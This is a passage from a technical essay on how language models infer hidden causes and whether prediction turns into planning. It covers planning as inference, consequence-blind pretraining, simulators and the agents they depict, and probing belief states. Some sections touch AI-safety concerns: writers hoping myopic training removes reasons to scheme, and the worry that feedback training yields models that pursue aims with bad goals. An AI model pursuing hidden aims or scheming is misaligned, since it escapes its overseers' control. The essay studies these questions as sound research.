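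A written chain of thought relaxes these limits. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, transformers can in principle solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A model can then propose an explanation, check it, and try another if it fails. Large searches still take many tokens. At ten tokens per combination, checking every combination of 20 possible faults would take over ten million tokens.

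Writing out its reasoning also lets a model use methods it learned from people. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano compares asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story with asking it to predict how a person would reason step by step about that outcome. If the reasoning leads to better answers, the model gets some of its ability from copying human steps. In pretraining, though, the model can't write notes before making a prediction, so it has only one forward pass unless the author wrote the reasoning down.

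### Which hidden causes reward search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would favor search. Suppose training can supply P bits of selection in total, and the network will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Building a network that can do x bits of search when it runs costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest equally among the situations. The total selection applied to each situation is then:

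(P − f(x)) / N + x

If each bit of search takes ten bits of training, so that f(x) = 10x, the best amount of search is none when there are fewer than ten kinds of situation, and as much as possible when there are more. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are questionable. The weakest assumption for inferring hidden causes is that every situation needs a completely different response. The signs that someone is angry, for example, are similar in a restaurant review and a letter to a landlord, so a mapping learned from one helps with the other.

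Many hidden causes of ordinary text are like this. An author's mood, expertise or native language shows in many small signs, and training provides a huge number of examples. A learned mapping can add up these signs, so comparing candidate causes for each text would probably improve predictions very little.

Search helps more when the hidden cause is a new combination of familiar parts, such as the key to a cipher, a set of interacting faults, or the culprit in a detective story. The model may never have seen the combination before, but it can check whether a proposed one fits the evidence. It also needs either few candidates or a way to tell when it is getting closer.

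For a hash, we can calculate how much such a search would reduce the loss. Suppose a text gives the hash of a random four-digit PIN and then the PIN itself. A predictor that can't reverse the hash has a loss of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, on the PIN. If it could test 1,000 possibilities, it would find the PIN a tenth of the time and have a loss of ln 9,000 otherwise, for an average of about 8.2. With a random 128-bit password, testing 1,000 possibilities would reduce the expected loss by less than 10⁻³³, so training would do practically nothing to encourage the search.

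Training may also fail to produce a search algorithm even when one would be useful. Training changes the parameters a little at a time, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. A model that already has good rules of thumb could develop search more gradually by using them to choose what to compare. Millidge notes that AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level, combines search with a learned network in this way, using the network to start the search from promising moves. A language model reading the server log could use familiar signs to narrow the 20 faults to three, which leaves eight combinations to compare.

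## How does inference about the past differ from planning in its mathematics?

Explaining the past and planning the future are similar enough that researchers have developed ways of planning by probabilistic inference, in which one algorithm can do both. But the best explanation and the best plan can be different options even when the numbers are the same.

### The best explanation and the best plan

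Suppose two routes lead to a railway station. Travellers on route A catch their train with probability 0.6, and travellers on route B catch it with probability 0.3. Out of habit, 90% of travellers take route B.

| Route | Probability of taking it | Probability of then catching the train | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

The probability that a traveller who caught the train took route B is 0.27 / (0.06 + 0.27), or about 0.82. But anyone who wants to catch the train should take route A, which doubles their chances compared with route B.

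To explain the traveller's success, we keep the observed result fixed, vary the route, and score each route by its prior times its likelihood (the last column of the table). To plan a trip, we keep the starting point fixed, vary the route, and score each route by its value, the benefit we expect from taking it. If catching the train is the only benefit, a route's value is its probability of success. This probability is also the likelihood in the explanation, so the two scores differ only by a factor of the prior.

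We could find out which calculation a system performs by changing the example. If more than a third of travellers took route A, it would become the more likely explanation of a caught train, but the best plan would stay the same. If route A charged a toll worth 40% of the benefit of catching the train, its value would fall to 0.2 and a planner would switch to route B. The explanation would stay the same unless the toll also changed which route people usually take.

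We might reason about travellers' past choices by asking which route we would choose in their place, much as analysts of finished chess games use engines that look ahead. *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments* (Verma and Rao, 2005) uses a single framework for planning and for goal-based imitation, in which a learner infers another agent's goal and then pursues it. Planning can supply the likelihoods for this inference because it shows which actions each possible goal would lead to.

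### Treating a goal as an observation

In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treated actions as hidden variables with their own prior probabilities. His method assumes the planner has reached the goal within a certain number of steps and computes the posterior over the actions that led there. In *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, Toussaint points out that sensor processing typically uses inference to compute a posterior over states of the world, and that the same methods can compute a posterior over actions. In *Planning as inference* (2012), Botvinick and Toussaint suggest that the brain may plan this way, by assuming it will receive a reward and inferring which actions make this most plausible. They compare this to Bayesian theories of vision, in which the brain infers what is in a scene from the image the scene produces.

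With the travellers' habits as the prior, this method would favor route B, which is bad advice. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) avoids the problem by giving every action the same prior, so route A has a posterior of 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. Another solution is to repeat the inference, using each posterior as the next prior. Each round doubles the odds of route A relative to route B, from 1:9 to 2:9, then 4:9. Route A becomes more probable than route B in the fourth round and exceeds 99% in the tenth. Botvinick and Toussaint describe a procedure of this kind that converges to the best plan. Someone explaining a single trip can't do this, because they would be counting the same evidence repeatedly.

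For longer problems, the algorithm passes numbers called messages from one step to the next. Suppose route A gets travellers to the station early two-thirds of the time and route B does so one-sixth of the time. Early travellers catch the train with probability 0.8 and late ones with probability 0.2. Working backward from the train, the algorithm gives "early" a message of 0.8 and "late" a message of 0.2. It then averages these for each route:

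- Route A: 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6
- Route B: 1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.2 = 0.3

A detective reconstructing a trip and a traveller planning one can both use these numbers. Forward messages give the probability of reaching each state from the start. In the earlier example of a document written by two alternating authors, the predictor's belief state, updated after every sentence, was a forward message.

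Levine extends the method from a single goal to rewards of different sizes. He gives every step an imaginary observation, "this step was optimal", with probability eʳ, where r is the reward for that step and is never above zero. If the results of actions are certain, assuming that every step was optimal gives each possible sequence of actions a probability proportional to e raised to its total reward. The logarithms of the backward messages then follow two equations:

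Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the state that follows from taking action a in state s. Q is the value of taking an action in a state, and V is the value of being in the state. These are almost the standard equations of reinforcement learning, but there V is normally the highest Q instead of this sum. When the rewards are large, the sum and the highest Q are nearly equal.

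Levine also notes that we can move an unequal prior over actions into the reward. The posterior depends only on the sum of an action's log prior and its Q-value, so making route B nine times as common as route A has the same effect as adding ln 9, or about 2.2, to the reward for taking route B. Someone who saw only a system's final scores couldn't tell whether they reflected a belief that route B is common or a preference for it.

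### Optimism about a random world

Observing a success also makes it more likely that the traveller was lucky. A traveller on route B reaches the station early with probability 0.17, but once we learn that they caught the train, that probability rises to 0.44. This update is correct for a trip that has already happened, but it is wishful thinking for a planner to make it before setting out by assuming success.

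This does no harm in choosing between the two routes, because route A still has the higher probability of success. It can do harm when rewards vary in size. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of −1, while a risky one gives 0 or −20 with equal probability. The risky action has an expected reward of −10. But when results are random, assuming optimality changes the equation for Q to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

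The risky action now scores log(0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e⁻²⁰), or about −0.69, which beats the safe action's −1. The terrible outcome barely affects the score because it is very unlikely given that everything went optimally. Levine notes that the method in essence assumes the agent can control random events as well as its own actions.

Levine solves this by keeping the probabilities of the world's events fixed and inferring only the actions. The equation then uses the ordinary average E[V(s′)], so the risky action scores −10 and the agent takes the safe one more than 99.9% of the time. He shows that this is a form of variational inference, which looks for the closest match to a posterior within a restricted set of distributions. Here the restriction rules out the exact posterior, which includes the updated beliefs about luck. An explanation should include these updated beliefs, but a sensible plan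 needs the original probabilities.

### Why planning matches none of the standard types of inference

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers use "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations. It compared the common ones with exact planning, which means choosing a policy (a rule for what to do in every state that might arise).

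| Type of inference | What it does with actions | What it does with random events |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Sums over them | Sums over them |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | Picks one sequence | Picks one sequence |
| Marginal MAP | Picks one sequence in advance | Sums over them |
| Planning | Picks the best action in each state | Sums over them |

A text predictor does marginal inference when it averages over explanations. Marginal inference can mislead a planner because it also averages over the planner's own later choices. For example, suppose a corridor leads to ten doors, with a sign on the only one that opens. If every door has the same prior, marginal inference gives the corridor a 10% chance of success and ranks it below an alternative with a 30% chance. But a planner who took the corridor would read the sign and always get through.

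MAP inference finds the single most probable combination of actions and events. Suppose one action can succeed through ten different chains of events, each with probability 0.06, and another through only one, with probability 0.35. MAP inference selects the second action, although the first succeeds 60% of the time and the second only 35%.

Marginal MAP inference correctly sums over the possible chains of events, but it fixes all the actions in advance. If a train is equally likely to leave from either of two platforms, a traveller who has to choose one before leaving home will be right half the time, while one who can wait and read the departure board will always be right.

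Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues express all four types as versions of one problem. Let x stand for the states, a for the actions, and f(x, a) for the product of the events' probabilities and the exponentials of the rewards. Each type of inference looks for the distribution q that maximises:

E_q[log f(x, a)] + H(q)

H is an entropy term, which measures how spread out q is, and it is the only part that differs between the types. For marginal inference, it is the full entropy of states and actions:

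H(x₁) + Σₜ [H(aₜ | xₜ) + H(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ)]

Planning leaves out H(aₜ | xₜ), the spread of the actions in each state, and keeps the rest. Marginal inference needs this term because several actions might account for the same result, and a good posterior gives each its share of the probability. A planner gains nothing by spreading its choice over several actions when one is better. In this form, planning still favors risk in the way Levine describes, but Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues include a setting that recovers ordinary expected reward in the limit.

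The differences matter mainly when the world is random. If each action has only one possible result, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all find the same best value. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested this on 5,000 artificial problems, small enough to solve exactly. In the most random problems, their approximate planning algorithm outperformed all the other types of inference, including exact versions. In the least random ones, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better than their algorithm. In another problem, the agent could give up some reward to make quick reactions less necessary. A planner based on marginal MAP, which can't plan to react, did this and earned a reward of 0.33, while their algorithm relied on reacting and earned 1.

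When a language model writes by itself, its environment is deterministic in this sense, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. The distinctions apply again when the model waits for a user's reply or a tool's output.

### Next-token probabilities as sums over futures

Language models choose one token at a time, but we can also define a distribution over texts by scoring each complete text. An energy-based model gives every text y a score R(y) and a probability proportional to exp R(y). According to *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023), a similar change occurred in linguistics in the 1990s, when Optimality Theory replaced complicated step-by-step procedures for generating speech with direct descriptions of what those procedures were apparently built to achieve.

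Suppose there are only four possible texts, and exp R(y) is 4 for "red wine", 3 for "red car", 1 for "red hat" and 2 for "blue whale". To sample a text word by word in proportion to these weights, a model has to begin with "red" 80% of the time, because the texts beginning with "red" have 8 of the total weight of 10. Calculating the probability of the first word therefore requires summing the weights of all the texts that begin with it.

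In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (2025), Blondel, Sander and colleagues prove that this conversion works in both directions. For any way of scoring complete texts, there is a next-token predictor with exactly the same probabilities, and the reverse is also true. If s is the text so far and y is the next token, the predictor's score for y is:

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

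Here r is the token's own contribution to the score of the complete text, and V is the logarithm of a sum over all possible continuations. These are Levine's equations for a world without randomness, with tokens as actions. Blondel and colleagues derive them from the chain rule of probability, which expresses the probability of a text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

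They also show that training both kinds of model on the same texts leads to the same best possible loss, provided that the models can represent any function. In experiments with very small vocabularies and short texts, transformers trained in these two ways reached nearly the same loss. The conversion can still be hard to compute, because turning scores for complete texts into next-token scores requires a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of length ten. Next-token training avoids this sum by learning the probabilities directly from examples.

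The equivalence applies to every next-token predictor, including one that only counts how often each word follows another, so it does not show that language models look ahead. If the predictor's scores are already log probabilities, the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1, so V is log 1, or zero, everywhere. We can write the same probability as an average over hidden causes or as a sum over futures, but neither formula shows how a trained network computes it.

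The sum over futures tells us more about a model after reinforcement learning. Developers commonly reward a model's responses while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. As Blondel and colleagues explain, the best possible result of this training gives each response a probability proportional to:

p_original(y) × exp R(y)

This has the same form as prior times likelihood, but R is now a reward. Suppose a model's original route recommendations match the travellers' habits. If it receives a reward of 1 whenever the traveller catches the train, the expected rewards are 0.6 for route A and 0.3 for route B, and the best model recommends route A only 13% of the time. This rises to 69% with a reward of 10 and 98% with a reward of 20. As the reward grows, the model moves from mostly repeating what people usually do to recommending what a planner would choose.

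### Does prediction look only backward?

A model that sees only the text so far might use it to work out what could come later, if this improved its predictions. Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024) tested this in *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, using GPT-2 small (128 million parameters) on Wikipedia articles. A separate network predicted what kinds of sentence were likely to come next, and the language model received several of these predicted sequences as extra input. With ten sequences of ten sentences each, the log loss was about 0.05 per token lower than when the model always received the same extra input. A predictor that looked only one sentence ahead achieved most of this gain. Looking further ahead and considering several futures lowered the loss by less than another 0.01.

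The network worked out the predicted sequences entirely from the earlier text, so they helped by adding computation, not new evidence about the article. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* reports that models given possible continuations as extra input outperformed ordinary transformers with more parameters on several tasks. It also reports that on some of these tasks, the benefit may have come from the extra computation rather than from what the continuations contained.

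Noci, Bachmann and colleagues argue in *Thinking into the Future* that next-token training forces a model to commit to one token at every step without exploring the plausible continuations. Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had argued in 2024 that such training is one cause of planning failures. Blondel and colleagues reply that the best possible next-token predictor already takes all continuations into account, so the failures must come from the difficulty of learning that predictor. The path puzzle described earlier supports them, since transformers can apparently represent its solution but ordinary training can hardly find it. Blondel and colleagues also concede that the task is demanding, because a network with access only to earlier tokens has to learn both how well the next token fits and the value of all its possible continuations.

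So it may be useful for a predictor to consider the future, but this doesn't make it a planner. It weights each future by how probable it is, whether or not anyone would want it. In the chess game from the first section, a program predicting a beginner's moves should give a substantial probability to the reply that allows checkmate, while a program choosing moves for Black would look ahead to the same checkmate and avoid that reply.

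## Can a model that only explains its context end up pursuing a plan?

A program that predicts the chess moves of a beginner who is trying to win isn't trying to win itself. But if the program also plays by drawing moves from its predictions, those moves may carry out the beginner's plan.

### Explaining a planner

A woman walking down the street suddenly pauses, turns and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or posted a letter and set off on her next errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people explain such behaviour by running a model of planning in reverse. For each goal the woman might have, the observer works out what someone with that goal would do and compares it with what she did:

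P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

This is Bayes' rule with the goal as the hidden cause. The likelihood comes from a planner, which gives each action a higher value the lower the expected cost of reaching the goal that way. It then assigns the action a probability proportional to exp(β × value). The person nearly always takes the best route when β is high and is erratic when it is low.

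In one experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a small maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap that led to one of the goals. When the dot went around the wall, people rated that goal as less likely if the wall had a gap than if it was solid. An agent heading for that goal would have gone through the gap, so people's explanation depended on a route the dot never took. Baker and colleagues also tested a much simpler rule, that the dot is heading for whichever goal it last moved towards. On many paths this rule agrees with inverse planning, although it involves no planning.

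The same method works on the chess game from the first section. Suppose one in five White players wants a quick checkmate on f7. Suppose also that these players play 2.Qh5 60% of the time and the others play it 5% of the time. After 2.Qh5, the probability that White wants the quick mate is 0.75. If players who want the mate then play 3.Bc4 90% of the time and the others play it 30% of the time, that move raises the probability to 0.90. Black now defends with 3...g6, which attacks the queen. White can retreat it to f3, where it threatens f7 again. If 80% of players who want the mate would do this and 30% of the others would, the predictor should give the move a probability of 0.75.

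A predictor could get the 80% by looking ahead from White's side and finding that the retreat renews the threat. It would then be planning on White's behalf as part of explaining and predicting White's moves. In an opening this common, it could instead rely on familiar games. Baker and colleagues similarly contrast planning with earlier systems that estimated the likely actions for each goal from large datasets. A planner can supply these probabilities in situations that no dataset covers, so it would help a chess predictor most in unfamiliar middle-game positions.

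### Intentions as causes

White's intention to give checkmate existed before 2.Qh5 and helped cause it, so it is a hidden cause in the past. But it is also an intention to capture on f7, which hasn't happened yet. A model's representation of this intention both explains the moves so far and predicts the moves to come. If the model is also choosing White's moves, the same representation will lead it to make the capture, and we could equally well call it a plan. The same ambiguity arises when a model writing verse represents a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it.

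In principle, an observer explaining White's moves and a player pursuing a plan should respond differently to a move that doesn't fit the plan. If White retreats the queen to d1, the observer should lower the probability that White wants the quick mate, whereas a player who still wanted it would look for another way to attack f7. A researcher could force this retreat on a model playing White and see what it did next. The result might still be hard to interpret, because a model that was accurately predicting a stubborn player would also return to the attack.

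### Looking ahead without choosing for effect

Next-token training gives a model good reason to think about the future, since this can help it predict the very next token. Writers on AI safety have nevertheless often described this training as myopic, in the hope that a short-sighted system would have no reason to scheme. The training is, however, consequence-blind, meaning that the model's outputs never affect the data on which it is scored, so pretraining doesn't reward it for choosing an output for its effects.

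This follows from the training procedure, in which every token comes from a file. A model could make the rest of a text very easy to predict by repeating one word forever, but this would gain it nothing in training, because the text in the file would stay the same. *Janus Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a person who has to predict the text of a manuscript in Oxford. The person might phone the librarian and ask what is in it. GPT would just predict the text, even if it could explain how to make such a call.

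Consequence-blindness describes what training rewards, so a trained network could in principle still compute the effects of its outputs. It also doesn't limit the behaviour a model can imitate. A consequence-blind model that predicts ambitious people will write text in which they seek power.

Attention lets later positions use the model's internal activations from earlier ones, so training adjusts the computation at each position partly to help with later tokens. For example, a model processing "The Eiffel Tower" may retrieve the tower's location at once, even though the next word is probably "is". In 2023, some researchers concluded that models sacrifice accuracy on the present token for accuracy on later ones. Others replied that this would happen only in a network that lacks the capacity for both computations.

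Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* by blocking the training signal from later losses to earlier positions. Later positions in the resulting network can still read earlier activations, but those activations contain only "breadcrumbs", information that was already useful for the earlier predictions. Wu and colleagues call information computed specifically for later use "pre-caching". In an artificial task designed to require pre-caching, ordinary training succeeded, while the restricted version did little or no better than always answering zero.

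On real text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with the restriction. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens reached only 5.33, so breadcrumbs accounted for most of the benefit of context. To measure how much preparing for later tokens hurts the current prediction, Wu and colleagues trained another network that took its past activations from the ordinary model and only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02 per token.

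Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. Current models are far larger and read much more than the 64 tokens used in these experiments, so they may pre-cache more. But even extensive pre-caching would be compatible with consequence-blind training, because the model would be preparing for text it could not change.

### What happens when the model writes

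In use, the model's outputs become part of its input. *Transcendence* (2024) describes a transformer, trained to predict chess transcripts, that plays whole games against the engine Stockfish. At each of the model's turns, the researchers give it the record of the game so far, including its own earlier moves, and take its continuation as the next move.

Suppose that such a model plays White with the probabilities from the earlier example. After 1.e4 e5, it assigns a probability of 0.2 to White aiming for the quick mate, so it plays 2.Qh5 with a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.16. If it samples this move, the record contains an early queen attack, and the probability that White wants the mate rises to 0.75. This makes 3.Bc4 likely, and playing it raises that probability to 0.90. If Black then overlooks the threat, the model will probably capture on f7 and win. The model sampled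 one fairly unlikely move and then continued in the way that best fitted it, without ever choosing checkmate as its aim.

The procedure gives every text the same probability as first drawing an aim from the prior and then writing as an author with that aim would. This follows from the rule for averaging over explanations. An ideal predictor that samples this way will therefore write texts in which aims are pursued about as often, and about as competently, as in the texts it learned from.

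### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The equivalence fails when a hidden cause of the text the model writes also affects something outside that text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results. When the model sees the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. But if the model has to choose, it picks a box at random. If it happens to pick box 1, it finds "box 1" in the record and becomes just as certain that the prize is there, although the real probability is still one half.

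The correct calculation treats the model's own choice as an intervention, which is written do(a) in the mathematics of causation. If θ is the position of the prize, a the choice and o the observed result, the two posteriors are:

- Watching an expert: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- Acting oneself: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second formula drops the factor P(a | θ), because a choice made without knowing θ is no evidence about θ. The action's results still count as evidence.

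Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert pulls the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model imitating the expert begins by pulling lever 3 and it pays nothing, the probability that lever 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. If the model counts its own pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 0.33 instead, and the model becomes more likely to pull lever 3 again even though it paid nothing. In two of the three runs shown, a model making this mistake settled on a wrong lever. With the correct formula, the model found the best lever in all three runs.

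The same mistake can make a language model confident in its own guess. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The people whose writing it learned from usually knew the author when they named one, so the model's next predictions treat the name as good evidence and build on it. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the rest of the context settles the question, and large when the context is ambiguous and the model has no way to learn more.

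The quick mate in the chess game is different because White had no earlier aim that the model could get wrong. The model makes its inference true by continuing the attack, but nothing it writes can make Maxwell the author of the paper. Its writing also can't determine what a user meant by a request. If the request is ambiguous and the model picks one reading, it may then treat its own first sentence as evidence that the user meant that reading.

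A related problem makes models avoid plans that they could carry out. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Choosing diamonds every time always wins, starting with hearts wins half the time whatever the player chooses next, and any other sequence loses. When people play at random, only a quarter of those who start with diamonds choose diamonds in both remaining rounds, so just a third of the winners started with diamonds. A model trained on these games and asked to continue the record of a winner will therefore start with hearts two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with diamonds, it would always choose diamonds in the remaining rounds, because every winner who started with diamonds did.

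### What changes when outputs feed back into training

Both problems shrink when developers train a model on its own actions and their results. A model that opens boxes at random and then trains on what it found will learn that its choices give no information about where the prize is. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with diamonds, from 1:2 to 1:1 and then 2:1, just as repeated inference did for the better route to the station. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in their setting, this process converges to the best possible strategy. They suggest that the reinforcement learning used to turn pretrained models into assistants improves them partly in this way.

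Such training also ends consequence-blindness, because an early word now affects the later text, which affects the score. Training on model-written text without checking results has a weaker effect. The text is still fixed while a model trains on it, but over several generations, each model's output becomes part of what the next one learns to predict. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own unchecked text would only confirm its delusions.

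It is unclear how much of this training it takes to turn a predictor into a planner. In a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, habryka and dxu discussed whether goal-directed reasoning could fit into one forward pass. dxu pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose network outputs probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win. The network learned its move probabilities by imitating the results of a search, so dxu expects that it looks beyond the next move internally. habryka found search easier to imagine over a whole response, and guessed that reinforcement learning could redirect much of the machinery for predicting the next token towards goals for the whole response. For instance, a model could learn to keep restating a long problem so that it stayed in the context. People rarely need to do this, so imitating them wouldn't teach it, but habryka thought that a few hundred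 to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might. habryka admitted having trouble making the general argument explicit.

An experiment with a chess model gives the guess some support. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, which predicts the move that a player of a given rating would make. The researchers chose positions where it predicts a serious mistake for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Probes could read 172 features of the position, such as whether a piece was under threat, from the model's activations with about 96% accuracy at every rating. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, to give the best move. At the lowest ratings, the model's accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the layer was trained only on activations from the highest rating.

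The network thus still had most of what it needed to predict a strong move even while it was predicting a weak one, and a small change was enough to make it predict the strong one. But Maia-2 could already solve these positions when predicting strong players. Each retrained layer also specialised in one feature and mostly did worse than the original on positions that depended on other features. Jiao and colleagues didn't test plans several moves deep, which would matter more for this question.

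### Agency or a depiction of agency

*Janus Simulators* discusses the pseudonymous writer janus's idea that a pretrained model is a simulator and the agents in its text are things it simulates. One model can write both a schemer and the rival who foils him without favoring either. Likewise, a model left to complete a chess transcript writes both White's moves and Black's. If it were pursuing White's plan, it could have Black overlook a threatened checkmate. A consequence-blind predictor would have Black defend as often as real players do in that position. We can therefore look for a model's own aims by checking whether it helps a character in ways that are beyond the character's own power.

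This supports the view that such text only depicts agency, but a real opponent still loses to the capture on f7, whether or not the model wanted it. When a program carries out the model's text as moves, messages or commands, a depicted plan has the same effects as any other. In this practical sense, the loop of prediction and sampling does produce agents, though the gambling machine and the card game suggest that they are often poor ones. They may keep acting on a wrong guess, or avoid a good strategy because people usually fail to finish it.

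One possible answer listed in *Janus Simulators* is that a pure simulator is nothing to worry about, but one trained with human feedback may successfully simulate an agent with bad goals. The results on retraining give this answer some support. Training a model on the results of its simulated agent's actions can remove both of the agent's weaknesses. But this training also rewards the model for the effects of what it writes, which removes the main reason for calling the agent only a depiction.

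## Do trained models represent the hidden causes of their context?

A network's predictions can match Bayes' rule even if nothing inside it corresponds to a hidden cause, as with the coin predictor that only counts heads and tosses. To find out whether trained models represent hidden causes, researchers train probes on the models' internal activations. A probe can also pick up information the network never uses, so researchers often then change the activations to see whether the predictions change to match.

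Suppose a probe can read from a network the probability that an expert wrote the text. The network may have computed this probability recursively, updating the previous value with each word. It may instead have learned a direct mapping from the words to the probability, or searched over explanations. The probe would give the same reading in all of these cases, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

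### Belief states in small transformers

Predicting a sequence may require working out the current position in it, even when the rule behind it is known. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Someone who joins at an unknown point and sees a 1 should think it twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random one, which gives the next bit a two-thirds chance of being 0. If the next bit is another 1, then the first 1 was fixed and the second was random, so a 0 must follow.

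For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three tokens. Each state favors a different token but can produce any of them, so a predictor never becomes certain of the state. A belief state here is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The belief states a predictor can reach form a fractal. When Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's final residual stream to this triangle, the same fractal appeared. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre, so the linear map couldn't have produced the pattern by itself.

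In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so the fractal might only reflect the network's predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations still closely followed distances between the belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The belief states were spread over several layers, and the final layer alone didn't contain them. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' proof that a network can predict perfectly even if its final vector isn't a belief state.

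### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule updates a belief state one token at a time, but a transformer layer reads all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 do instead. Their attention computes approximately:

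P(state now) + Σₛ [P(state now | token s) − P(state now)]

The first term is the best guess before any tokens arrive. Each token then adds its own correction, calculated as if it were the only token observed.

The unsigned text from earlier shows why this isn't enough. One technical term raises the probability of an expert from 0.40 to 0.73, a correction of 0.33. Adding this correction twice gives about 1.05, which isn't a probability, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.91. In the trained transformers, the small network that follows attention stretches and compresses the sums so that they closely match the true belief states. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted the attention step in detail but didn't find a full description of this second step.

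Their theory also explains how much weight older tokens get. If the hidden state has a 15% chance of moving to each of the other two states at every step, a token's correction should be multiplied by 0.55 at each step, and the learned attention weights decayed at about this rate. If the state changes more than two-thirds of the time, the correction should alternate between positive and negative. One attention head can't produce this pattern because attention weights are never negative, and networks with one head predicted worse in this case. Networks with two heads learned the pattern. The networks thus learn a non-recursive mapping that approximates a recursive update. The attention formula fitted best when tokens were moderately informative about the state, and Piotrowski and colleagues tested only this family of processes.

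In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave small transformers a harder version of the task. Each sequence began with the probabilities of a newly drawn hidden Markov model, which a transformer with 2.7 million parameters had to apply to the observations that followed. Its predictions had an average KL divergence of only about 0.0001 from the exact Bayesian predictions.

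In another of their tasks, a random one-to-one matching pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and the network has to predict the output for a new input after seeing some of the pairs. Its predictions were again very close to the exact posterior, which gives equal probability to every output that hasn't appeared yet. After seven pairs, that is 1/13 each. The network only has to keep track of which outputs have appeared, and it never needs to represent a complete matching. Agarwal and colleagues describe the network's behavior as hypothesis elimination, and seven pairs do reduce the number of possible matchings from 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) to 13! (about 6.2 billion).

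### Inferring a common cause from its effects

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) gives the most complete account of how a network reasons from effects to a cause. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with two layers and 4,051 parameters, on data from three contexts, each with its own six symbols. In every context, a cause is positive or negative with equal probability, and each of its two effects matches it with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The network sees one symbol for the cause and one for each effect, in random order, and then three more symbols from a randomly chosen context.

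When both effects come first, predicting the last symbol means inferring the cause. This is easiest to calculate in log-odds, ln(P(cause is positive) / P(cause is negative)). A positive effect contributes λ = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.39 when p is 0.8. Two positive effects give log-odds of 2λ, or 2.77, so the probability that the cause is positive is 0.94. If one effect is positive and the other negative, their contributions cancel and the probability is 0.5.

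For each of three contexts in turn, Mohammadpour and Franke removed the cause from that context's training data whenever it came after both effects, and trained 15 networks. A network could still learn from the held-out context how strongly a single effect indicates the cause, and from the other two contexts how two effects combine. It then had to use both pieces of knowledge together for symbols it had never seen in that arrangement.

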